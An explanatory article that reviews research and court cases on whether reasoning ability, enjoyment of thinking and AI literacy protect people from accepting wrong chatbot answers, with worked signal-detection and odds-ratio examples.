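# Does cognitive ability or AI literacy protect against overtrusting chatbot answers?

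## What is overtrust, and what would count as protection?

Overtrust is believing a chatbot to be more reliable than it is on the question at hand. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to write fluent replies. They will answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong. Overtrust is easy because a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers have asked whether people are less prone to overtrust if they reason well, enjoy thinking, have had more schooling, know the subject, or know how AI systems work and fail. The answer depends partly on what counts as protection, since anyone can accept fewer wrong answers by believing less of everything a chatbot says.

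An early and unusually well-documented example comes from a New York court. In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz was trying to save a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca, which wanted the court to dismiss it as filed too late. He had practised for about 30 years, but in state courts, and the argument depended partly on federal bankruptcy law, which he did not know. He asked ChatGPT, and one of the precedents it supplied, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, did not exist, although it came with a citation, a docket number and the names of three real judges.

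According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz knew of free websites that display a decision when one types in its citation. He looked for *Varghese*, could not find it, and submitted the case to the court anyway. (Castel thought the testimony was consistent with a search before the first brief or only before a later filing.) Schwartz told himself that the decision might be unpublished or hard to access, and testified, "I just never thought it could be made up."

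Schwartz's testimony needs some caution. Castel found that he had acted in bad faith and disbelieved him on another point, and Schwartz had a motive to say he had been honestly mistaken. Castel also called the fake decision's legal analysis "gibberish", and the story in it changes partway from a wrongful death to a passenger turned away from an overbooked flight. An experienced lawyer who read the decision closely could have seen that something was wrong.

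Many others have since made the same mistake. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the vendor Vaquill. The Guardian, as quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reported in November that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. It added that most of the year's AI errors in court came from people without legal qualifications who were representing themselves. This doesn't show that expertise protects, because nobody knows how many lawyers and how many laypeople asked a chatbot for precedents and threw out the false ones. Experiments can show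 which group is more careful.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust is what a person feels or believes about a chatbot, while reliance is what the person does with its answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because people also rely on a system for reasons largely unrelated to trust, such as saving time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that a person may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them, and such trust is a poor indicator of whether they use it well.

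In the Avianca case, for example, Schwartz could not practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. He relied on a chatbot's answer but, as far as the order shows, had no opinion of the chatbot.

Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting an answer that is right. Most experiments measure these behaviours, so most of the evidence on "overtrust" is evidence on overreliance, and readers have to infer the attitude of trust from it. A related term is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even against other available evidence, such as Schwartz's empty search result.

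People can also rely on AI advice too little, which is called underreliance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which 1,229 people judged skin lesions, suspected deepfake videos, news headlines and other material with AI advice. When the advice contradicted their own view, people adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Most of these AI systems were specialised classifiers, not chatbots, and people behave differently when they already have a view to defend. Still, these results are evidence against assuming that everyone accepts too much AI advice.

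### The standard experiment

To measure overreliance, researchers have to know when the chatbot is wrong, and the simplest way is to choose which of its answers will be wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot that the researchers described as similar to ChatGPT. They wrote the replies beforehand so that every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Participants did not know this ratio and never found out how they had done. Replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers counted a reply as accepted if the participant's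 final answer matched Theta's.

| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

Studies like this often report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group or condition by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. When Theta was right and gave an explanation, participants accepted its answer 78.2% of the time, or odds of about 3.59 to 1. Without the explanation, they accepted it 67.2% of the time, or about 2.05 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore about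 1.75, although participants were only 1.16 times as likely to accept the answer when it came with an explanation (78.2% divided by 67.2%). The difference between the two ratios grows as an outcome becomes more common, and acceptance of chatbot answers is usually very common.

In the answer-only row of the table, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers were often the ones people would have given unaided. People can therefore agree with a chatbot without relying on it.

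*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a design that deals with this, in which people answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Overreliance is switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and underreliance is rejecting the AI's right answer after starting out wrong. Trials where the person and the AI agree from the start can't be used to measure reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this procedure. One drawback is that people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has no initial answer.

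A made-up chatbot with fixed replies may also be too artificial. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this concern in an earlier study, where 16 people talked freely with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in 9 of those 13 the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants rejected only one of the 34 correct first replies. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they accepted a right one (5.97). The study was very small, but its results are in the same direction.

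### Better judgement or plain suspicion

If people who score high on some trait accept fewer wrong answers, they may be better at spotting errors, or they may just be harder to convince, in which case they will also reject more right answers. The first explanation is about discrimination, which is how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how many they accept overall. The second is about response bias, which is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting answers, whatever their quality.

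Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed to study perception, puts a number on each. Let $H$ be the share of right answers a person accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers they accept. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28. Discrimination, $d'$ ("d-prime"), is zero for someone who accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, and it rises as the gap between the two rates widens. Response bias, $c$, is negative for someone who leans towards accepting answers. Berger and colleagues use this convention. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) instead counts a caught error as the hit, which leaves $d'$ unchanged but reverses the sign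 of $c$.

Suppose a user accepts 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Training A lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 30% and leaves acceptance of right ones at 90%. Training B makes the user warier of all answers, lowering acceptance to 70% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones. A decision is appropriate if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | $d'$ | $c$ | Appropriate decisions if the chatbot is right 80% of the time | Appropriate decisions if it is right 50% of the time |
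|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80% | 65% |
| Training A | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86% | 80% |
| Training B | 0.78 | −0.14 | 68% | 65% |

The last two columns are weighted sums. For the untrained user with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the sum is 0.8 × 0.9 (right answers accepted) plus 0.2 × 0.4 (wrong answers rejected), or 0.80.

Both trainings reduce overreliance, so both would look successful in a study that showed people only wrong answers. Only training A improves judgement. Training B makes users warier but slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether it does harm overall depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the share of appropriate decisions falls from 80% to 68%. If it is right half the time, the share stays the same. If it is right only 20% of the time, the share rises from 50% to 62%.

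A neutral response bias is not always best, either. Training B brings $c$ closest to zero but gives the worst result with the better chatbot. Berger and colleagues derive the general rule that leaning towards accepting an AI system's advice improves a person's results when the system is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

Wrong acceptances and needless rejections often differ in how much harm they do, though the discussion so far has weighted them equally. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, training B prevents 4 wrong acceptances and causes 16 needless rejections per 100 answers. That is a poor trade for trivia, but it would be a good one wherever a wrong acceptance does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection, as it may with drug doses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as being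 too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as being too strict for them.

Kim and colleagues analysed agreement and accuracy, not $d'$, but their percentages allow rough estimates of it. With Theta's answer alone, $d'$ is about −0.33, negative because the questions were misleading. Adding sources raises it to about 0.15 and hardly changes $c$. Adding an explanation raises $d'$ only to −0.17, while $c$ goes from −0.61 to −0.86. Sources therefore mostly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made them more accepting. These values come from averages over all participants, and an estimate for any one person would be much less reliable. Somebody who accepts all four wrong answers has an $F$ of 100%, which makes the formula infinite. A common correction adds half a count to the acceptances and one to the total, which turns four out of four into 90%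 and keeps the result finite, but four answers are still very few to judge a person by.

To count as protection in the full sense, a trait or a lesson should go with better discrimination between correct and wrong answers. People could accept fewer wrong answers just because they are more suspicious of all answers.

### Where a decision can go wrong

A wrong chatbot answer can do damage only if someone consults the chatbot. That person may then suspect an error, check the answer, and replace it with a correct one. Cognitive ability and AI literacy could each help at one of these steps but be useless or even harmful at another.

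Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man who decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and he arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had studied nutrition in college, and the doctors write that this inspired the experiment. They never saw the conversation, so nobody can say what ChatGPT told him or whether it gave a warning. But the case suggests how a little education could lead someone to consult a chatbot about a question that a less confident person would have taken to a doctor.

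People often need to know something about a topic already to suspect that a chatbot's answer is wrong. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking the chatbot Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but memory was not part of the study. Illingworth noticed because he had written the study, and he doubts that he would have caught the error in anyone else's paper.

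Sometimes a wrong answer contradicts itself. One of Theta's wrong replies stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. A reader could catch this by comparing the numbers, without knowing any geography. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves in a similar way. Participants accepted those 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong explanations that were consistent. The contradictions therefore helped, but most people still missed them or accepted the answer anyway.

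People often don't check chatbot answers. Four of the eight replies each participant saw had links to sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, while 45 opened at least one every time. At work, checking may also be someone else's job. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Britain's chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), examined a police report that cited a football match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. An interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's own intelligence unit. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), concluded that the force had failed to do even basic due diligence. A routine check might have caught the error, as might a clever officer.

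Replacing a wrong answer is another separate step. When Theta was wrong and participants opened a source, they ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Nearly two thirds of the checks still ended in a wrong answer. Schwartz's check also failed. He found nothing but explained that away because he did not know that a chatbot could invent a case, which more skill at looking up cases would not have taught him.

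The standard experiment mostly measures whether people doubt the chatbot's answer and, when there are sources to open, whether they check it. It gives every participant the answer, so it cannot show who would have asked. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" automatically gets the right "no", whereas outside the laboratory a person may reject an answer and have no other. A trait that seems to offer no protection in such an experiment might still affect whether someone asks a chatbot at all.

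### The traits

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Researchers measure it with timed reasoning tests, for example by asking for the missing piece of a visual pattern.

Cognitive reflection is the readiness to question a tempting first answer, and it is usually measured with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Its best-known item asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. Many people first think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost 1.10 dollars and the pair 1.20, so the correct answer is five cents. The arithmetic is easy, so the item mainly tests whether a person stops to do it. Cognitive reflection might reasonably be expected to affect trust in chatbots, because a fluent reply is also a tempting first answer, although it comes from the chatbot rather than the person's own intuition.

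Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, so a person can score high and still think badly. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially proportions and probabilities; a simple test item is converting "1 in 1,000" to a percentage. Researchers usually measure education as years of schooling or highest qualification, so it is a rough stand-in for many things at once.

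AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and the skill to use and judge them. Some studies test it, while others ask people to rate themselves, which is a weaker method. Metacognitive accuracy is how closely people's estimates of their own performance match their actual performance. It also matters, because people who wrongly feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

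These traits overlap. People who do well on reasoning tests also tend to be more numerate and to have more education, so a study that measures only one of these traits may be detecting the effect of another.

A trait may also predict reliance directly, as when more numerate people accept fewer wrong answers, or it may be a moderator, a trait or circumstance that makes some other effect larger or smaller. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, gave 57 people a health question to research with one of two chatbot personas, which differed in warmth and formality. The persona's effect on how people checked sources varied with their health literacy, so health literacy was a moderator. The sample is small for detecting such a pattern, so the finding is tentative at best. But any trait listed here might similarly affect who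 benefits when a chatbot shows its sources, even if it doesn't change how often people accept wrong answers on average.

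## Do people who reason well resist wrong chatbot answers?

If people who solve the bat-and-ball problem are as careful with chatbots, they should also notice when a chatbot gives the tempting wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at problems of this type. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

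### Three experiments with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave gave each participant seven problems from a reworded version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, so that people who knew the famous problems would be less likely to recognise them. Participants typed their answers instead of choosing from a list. Most also had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) built into the survey and could use it as much as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some problems, picked at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong one on the others. For the original bat and ball problem, the tempting wrong answer would be ten cents. Every answer came with a short explanation.

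Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. The other 238 solved 71.0% when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. People therefore did worse with a faulty chatbot than with no chatbot, even though using it was optional.

Participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. After opening it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. These rates show that participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent ($d'$ of about 0.62) but leaned very strongly towards accepting both ($c$ of about −1.14). *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* also found a high rate of following wrong advice. Students with open access to ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations.

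These habits almost fully account for the accuracy figures. When the chatbot was accurate, participants left it closed on 45.6% of problems. If they had solved 45.8% of those, like the people who had no chatbot, and got 92.7% of the rest right by following its advice, they would have scored 71.3% overall, close to their actual score of 71.0%.

Having a chatbot also made people more confident in their answers (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without one), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more faulty answers were not reliably less confident. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a larger rise in confidence among students who talked with a chatbot that argued against their first answer to a question they had been unsure about. Their average confidence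 rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who were right went from 51% to 47%.

### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. A student who copies a chatbot's solution to a math problem, for example, has surrendered. They contrast this with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a limited task but keeps control of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of generative AI and mathematics problems, gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the student still has to work out what to calculate.

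The distinction is part of a larger theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that this theory faces significant challenges as it stands, and they defend a rival account called System 0. The experimental finding that people gave the chatbot's wrong answers does not depend on which account is right.

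Because their experiments recorded answers but not thoughts, Shaw and Nave identified surrender from behaviour. When someone had opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they counted the case as surrender if the person gave that answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the problem. Across the three studies, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

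These labels fit the definitions only loosely. Someone who studied the chatbot's wrong explanation carefully and found it convincing would be counted as surrendering, even though their scrutiny was not minimal. It is also odd to count rejecting the chatbot's answer and working out one's own as handing over a task. It is safer to read the 73.2% as a rate of overreliance than as a measure of how little people thought. Shaw and Nave say that surrender need not be irrational, because it can be sensible to defer to a system that is usually better. Their participants had little reason to expect a chatbot to fail on half of a set of short puzzles.

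### What intelligence and need for cognition predicted

After the problems, participants took a two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence. They also filled in a five-item questionnaire on need for cognition and a three-item one on trust in AI. The table gives the results of Study 1 as odds ratios. Each ratio compares people who differ by one standard deviation on a trait, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than five people in six.

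| One standard deviation more of | Opening the chatbot | Following faulty advice once opened | Right answers when the chatbot was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (uncertain) | 0.23 | 1.96 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (uncertain) | 1.86 |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |

In this study, more intelligent people were much less likely to follow faulty advice. Taken at face value, an odds ratio of 0.23 would lower the rate from 80% for an average participant to about 48% for someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence. The real difference is probably smaller, because the model's odds ratios describe a single typical participant and show stronger effects than ratios calculated from group averages. More intelligent people may also have opened the chatbot less often, but that result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

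People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, opened the chatbot less often. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. The estimate of 0.74 suggests protection, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 1.51, so the data are compatible with anything from a considerable benefit to some harm. These people still got more problems right when the chatbot was faulty, probably in part because they opened it less often.

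Study 1 also included a questionnaire on need for cognitive closure, the wish for a definite answer and the dislike of ambiguity. People who scored high on it opened the chatbot about as often as others but were more likely to adopt its answers (odds ratio 2.11, p = 0.036). Shaw and Nave did not use the questionnaire in their later studies, so those studies did not retest this result.

In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on all problems but one, and about half of them had a limit of 30 seconds per problem. This time neither fluid intelligence (p = 0.48) nor need for cognition (p = 0.16) predicted whether people who opened the chatbot followed its advice. Trust in AI again predicted this, with an odds ratio of about 2.5. The time limit did not noticeably change any of these relationships.

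The two studies analyze different outcomes, so the Study 2 result for intelligence may not be the failure to replicate that it looks like. The ratio of 0.23 in Study 1 is for following faulty advice, whereas the Study 2 analysis is for following the chatbot's advice in general, right or wrong. If intelligent people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two tendencies could cancel out. Study 2 is therefore evidence that intelligence does not make people generally less willing to accept answers, but it provides little evidence about whether intelligence helps them pick out the wrong ones.

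Study 2 also provides weaker evidence about who consults the chatbot. Shaw and Nave compared 315 people who opened it at least twice with 170 who opened it once or never. The two groups had almost identical intelligence scores, at 6.12 and 6.16 out of 13. Those who rarely opened it scored higher on need for cognition (3.57 against 3.36), with an extremely small reported p-value. However, the test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom when it should have fewer than 485, the number of people compared, so Shaw and Nave seem to have counted each participant several times. In the paper's other analysis, need for cognition only weakly predicted who used the chatbot (p = 0.10).

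The people who rarely opened the chatbot were not clearly better at the problems either. They got 51.5% right without a time limit, while participants overall got 46.9% right on the one problem where no chatbot was available. Chance could easily explain the difference.

### Trust in AI predicts more

Study 3 added payment and feedback, which reduced overreliance but did not end it. Shaw and Nave then pooled the data from all three studies. Their main measure compared the odds of a right answer when the chatbot was accurate with the odds when it was faulty. The odds were about 16 times as high when it was accurate, and the ratio would be 1 for a person whom the chatbot never influenced. An extra standard deviation of need for cognition multiplied the ratio by 0.83, which would lower it from 16 to about 13. An extra standard deviation of fluid intelligence multiplied it by 0.69, which would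 lower it to about 11, and an extra standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied it by 2.81, which would raise it to about 45.

The comparison of surrender with offloading gave larger ratios in the same order. The odds ratios were 0.46 for need for cognition, 0.37 for fluid intelligence and 4.36 for trust. Inverting the ratios below 1 puts all three on one scale, on which need for cognition changes the odds 2.2-fold, intelligence 2.7-fold and trust 4.4-fold. In Study 1, however, intelligence changed the odds of following faulty advice more than trust did (4.3-fold against 3.5-fold), though the confidence intervals for those two estimates overlap widely.

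Some of the correlation between trust and reliance could run from reliance to trust. Participants answered the questionnaire after the problems, so those who had just relied on the chatbot several times may have concluded that they trusted it. It is also unsurprising that people who say they trust AI rely on it. Intelligence and need for cognition are more informative predictors than trust because they are not opinions about AI.

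Trust also seems to make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found this response bias among dermatologists. Those with higher trust made better use of correct advice but were less successful at keeping their own correct judgement when the advice was wrong.

### Equal resistance can produce unequal scores

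Some of the apparent benefit of intelligence may just be skill at these problems. Intelligent people solve more of them without a chatbot, so they will get more right even when a chatbot gives wrong answers.

In a hypothetical example, a stronger solver gets 70% of such problems right without help and a weaker solver gets 30%. Both open the chatbot on half of the problems and always follow it when it is right. They are equally easy to mislead, because both follow it 80% of the time when it is wrong. When they reject its answer, they solve the problem at their usual rate.

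In a hypothetical example, a stronger and a weaker solver each get 100 problems and a faulty chatbot. The stronger solver doesn't use the chatbot on 50 problems and solves 35 of them. On the other 50, the stronger solver follows the chatbot's wrong answer 40 times and rejects it 10 times, solving 7 of those 10, for a total of 42 correct. The weaker solver gets 15 right without the chatbot and 3 after rejecting its answer, for a total of 18.

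| Measure | Stronger solver | Weaker solver |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the chatbot is faulty | 42% | 18% |
| Followed faulty advice once opened | 80% | 80% |
| Rejected faulty advice and solved the problem | 14% | 6% |
| Right answers when the chatbot is accurate | 85% | 65% |
| Gap between accurate and faulty chatbot | 43 points | 47 points |

Accuracy with a faulty chatbot does not measure resistance to its wrong answers. Two people who resist equally can still differ in accuracy, with an odds ratio of about 3.3. The odds ratios in Study 1, 1.96 for intelligence and 1.86 for need for cognition, have this weakness.

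Ability may not explain the whole ratio of 1.96, though. With the habits in the example, ability alone would produce that ratio only if scoring one standard deviation higher on the two-minute test went with solving about 71% of problems unaided, up from the average participant's 45.8%. A difference that large would be surprising for such a short test. More intelligent participants may also have opened the chatbot less often or been better at resisting its wrong answers.

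The comparison of surrender with offloading has the same problem, because it counts a rejection as offloading only if the person then solves the problem. The stronger solver surrenders 80 times for every 14 cases of offloading, and the weaker solver 80 times for every 6. With failed attempts left out, the odds ratio is 0.43, compared with Shaw and Nave's 0.37 for intelligence and 0.46 for need for cognition. The two imaginary people probably differ more in ability than people one standard deviation apart on either trait, so this doesn't show that the real results are entirely an artefact. But these ratios can't show how much of the difference is due to resistance.

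The gap between scores with accurate and faulty advice is a better measure because ability barely affects it. Expressed as an odds ratio, the gap is 7.8 for the stronger solver and 8.5 for the weaker one. However, it depends heavily on how often people open the chatbot. Suppose two people each solve half of the problems unaided and respond to advice exactly as before, but one opens the chatbot on 70% of problems and the other on 30%. The frequent user scores 85% with an accurate chatbot and 22% with a faulty one, while the occasional user scores 65% and 38%. The pooled result for need for cognition could therefore mean only that people who enjoy thinking open the chatbot less often.

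Asking a chatbot less often protects users from its wrong answers, but they also miss some of its right ones. If the chatbot is right half of the time, the two users have almost the same overall score, 53.5% and 51.5%. If it is usually right, the occasional user does clearly worse. A small gap between a user's scores with accurate and faulty chatbots is also not a sign of good judgement. Someone who never uses the chatbot has no gap. Someone who solves half of the problems unaided, always asks, accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one makes the best possible use of the chatbot, but has a gap of 50 points, scoring 100% with an accurate chatbot and 50% with a faulty one.

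The study's best measure is how often people followed faulty advice once they had opened the chatbot, because it excludes problems they solved alone and doesn't require a correct answer after they reject the advice. In the example, this rate is equal, as it should be. The ratio of 0.23 for intelligence comes from this measure, which showed no reliable effect of need for cognition.

This measure has the same flaw as Theta's misleading questions, because anyone who would have answered ten cents anyway will seem to have followed the chatbot. Suppose that on problems where they open the chatbot, the two solvers accept its answer 60% of the time and work out their own the other 40%, and that all of their own wrong answers are the tempting one. The stronger solver will match the faulty answer 72% of the time and the weaker solver 88%. The odds ratio is then 0.35, even though both defer to the chatbot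 equally often. So the 0.23 is probably partly an artefact too, though it would take a large difference in ability to produce all of it.

These problems affect trust in AI less. In Study 1, the questionnaires and the intelligence test correlated only weakly with one another (all correlations were between −0.19 and 0.19), so people who trusted AI more were not simply those who scored lower on the intelligence test.

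Researchers could separate ability from resistance by having people answer before and after they see the chatbot's reply, or by having the chatbot give a wrong answer that few people would reach unaided. Study 1 did neither, and the participants who had a chatbot never worked without it, so there is no measure of what each could do alone. Study 2 gave everyone one problem without the chatbot, but one problem is a very weak measure of a person's ability.

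Arguably, the ability to solve the problem is how people resist a wrong answer, not a confound. To see that ten cents is wrong, a person has to do the subtraction, which nearly gives the right answer. The data fit this view. When participants in the three studies rejected a faulty answer, they solved the problem about 73% of the time, compared with 45.8% for people without a chatbot in Study 1. Either people mostly rejected the chatbot's answer after finding the right one, or the better solvers did most of the rejecting.

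This would protect people, but only on problems they can solve without help. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. For those questions, good reasoners would have to recognize a doubtful answer without knowing the right one, and CRT problems are a poor test of whether they can.

### Other experiments on reasoning ability

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) tested 780 employees in Türkiye on 24 workplace decisions, such as choosing a supplier or planning stock. For each one, participants read the evidence, made a decision, saw an AI recommendation and decided again. The recommendation was wrong in 12 of the 24. Participants also took tests of reasoning, working memory and cognitive reflection.

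People who did better on these tests made more correct final decisions. The correlation was 0.46 for reasoning and 0.34 for both working memory and cognitive reflection, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figure for cognitive reflection may be lower because that test had only four questions and gave inconsistent results, which weakens any correlation. A standard correction for unreliable tests raises the figures to about 0.51 for reasoning and 0.46 for cognitive reflection.

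These correlations also use accuracy as the outcome, so they have the same weakness as the accuracy results in Shaw and Nave's study. Good reasoners would presumably have made better decisions than poor reasoners even without AI advice.

Mizrak and colleagues tested this more directly, using wrong recommendations that sounded confident. They predicted that people who did well on the whole set of decisions would be less susceptible to these recommendations, but found no such protection. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, though not statistically significant (p = 0.11). This null result applies to skill at the task, not to intelligence. It is also imprecise because it depends on only 12 wrong recommendations, each for a different decision.

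Participants accepted about a third of the incorrect recommendations, compared with four in five in Shaw and Nave's Study 1. These participants had the relevant evidence in front of them and had already made their own decision. They also saw every recommendation, whereas Shaw and Nave's rate covers only the problems on which people chose to ask for help.

Trust in AI was virtually uncorrelated with accuracy among the Turkish employees (−0.007). This is compatible with Shaw and Nave's finding that trust was a strong predictor. If trusting people accept more advice, both right and wrong, and half of the advice is wrong, their gains and losses in accuracy should roughly cancel.

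Questions without a correct answer avoid the confound with ability. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used moral dilemmas, such as whether it is appropriate to push one person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five (the footbridge dilemma). Older adults gave a judgement on a six-point scale, read a counterargument written by a language model and judged again. The researchers recorded who crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

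In one analysis, IQ made no detectable difference to whether people changed sides on a moral dilemma in response to a chatbot's arguments (p = 0.38). In another, people with lower IQs changed sides more often (p = 0.002). The odds ratio was 0.94 per IQ point, or about 0.4 per standard deviation (15 points). Attitudes towards AI did not predict changing sides in either analysis. The second result suggests that intelligence can go with resistance to a chatbot's arguments even when there is no correct answer to work out. But changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is not an error, so it is hard to call this resistance protection.

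### Other experiments on need for cognition

Many researchers expect need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, to protect people from overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list a low need for cognition among the reasons for overreliance, citing a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on cognitive forcing (interface features that make people think before they accept advice). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites the same work for the finding that people high in need for cognition make better decisions with AI support. This is weak evidence that they resist wrong answers, because people who enjoy thinking may decide better without AI too.

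Jones and colleagues have better evidence, because they recorded people's answers before the chatbot tried to change them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and answered again. Participants in the first three experiments, all psychology undergraduates, also completed a ten-trait questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion.

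Need for cognition was the trait most clearly linked to resistance. For each additional standard deviation in this trait, students were 3.9 percentage points less likely to end up with the advisor's answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points less toward it, after controlling for their initial confidence. After correction for testing ten traits, the result for confidence remained significant, but the result for answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

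The effect is small. In the third experiment, chatbots in conversation talked 42% of students out of the correct answer they had been most sure of, and a difference of four points would still leave nearly as many misled. A small effect is compatible with Shaw and Nave's Study 1, where the estimate for need for cognition leaned towards protection but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

It is also unclear whether these students were better at spotting false claims. The analysis adjusted for whether the advisor was arguing for the truth, so the 3.9 points are an average over true and false claims. Students who enjoy thinking were harder to persuade overall, but if they resisted true claims as much as false ones, the effect would be only a response bias.

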